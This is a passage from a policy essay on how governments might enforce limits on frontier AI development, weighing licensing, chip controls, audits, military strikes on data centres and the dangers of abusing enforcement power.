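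A licence is stronger because it doesn't depend on how a company weighs the penalty against the prize. If a developer needs a licence to train a large model, and cloud companies may not rent it chips without one, a refusal blocks the project. Neither the Californian nor the European law requires a licence for training, though the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in Europe. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but not before it trains one. Amodei's proposed law would go further by letting the American government block training.

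Audits make every other penalty more effective by raising the chance of detection, but they have no force alone. An auditor who reports to a regulator that can stop a training run matters far more than one who reports to the company's directors.

Penalties on individuals may also deter more than fines that shareholders pay. An executive who risked prison, as the gene editor in China did, would have to weigh that against his own share of the prize. Fist and colleagues recommend incentives to leave the riskiest research. These would suit a tempted company, because it wants its rivals to slow down too. A government would probably need the licence and the control over chips to stop an unconditional gambler with enough money.

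### The dangers of enforcement

A government that attacks a rival's data centres to prevent an AI catastrophe risks starting a nuclear war. Suppose the rival's project has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and an attack would delay it for two years, in which safety research would halve that chance. The attack would lower the danger by 10 percentage points. If a nuclear war would be equally bad, the attack makes sense only if it has less than a 10 per cent chance of starting one. If the intelligence reports are only 50 per cent likely to be right about the project, the limit falls to 5 per cent. A government that also feared domination by its rival would accept a higher risk of war, but it would have to estimate all these probabilities quickly.

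Waiting also has dangers. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the long period before AGI, when no state can tell how close the others are. Deterrence that delayed AI for many years without better inspections would prolong that uncertainty.

People who agree that force may be necessary disagree about how openly to threaten it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told Shapira that some things "don't have to be said". Harris thinks the US Senate would never ratify a treaty, but he expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into an emergency deal. He wants the tools to enforce that deal ready beforehand. A vague threat gives less offence in peacetime, but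 it may leave a rival unsure which actions would provoke force.

Using force against a project can also prolong it. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then turned to a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war. Some historians think the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to build nuclear weapons. An AI project that survived an attack might likewise move its chips to smaller, hidden sites and stop any safety testing it had done openly.

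A state can misuse the same weapons to win the race. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (September 2026) described a report by the Center for a New American Security as suggesting attacks to stop China from reaching AGI first. That description is AI-generated, and the report itself may be more guarded. A state that attacked its rival and continued its own project would be using force to keep its lead. The rival would then have strong reason to strike back, even if it had been willing to stop its own project.

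A national agency that can forbid training runs and inspect every large data centre would hold great power over an industry that most other industries may come to depend on. A government could use that power to favour friendly companies, silence critics who work in AI, or keep the best models for its own police. Court review and publication of the agency's decisions would limit this, but secrecy about dangerous methods would make both harder.

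The United States and China would have the most chips, the best intelligence and the means to attack almost any other country. They could punish a small state's violations and excuse their own, as the veto in MIRI's draft would allow. Enforcement by powerful states can go badly, as it did when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003. They justified the invasion largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors had not found and which turned out not to exist. No country was in a position to stop them.
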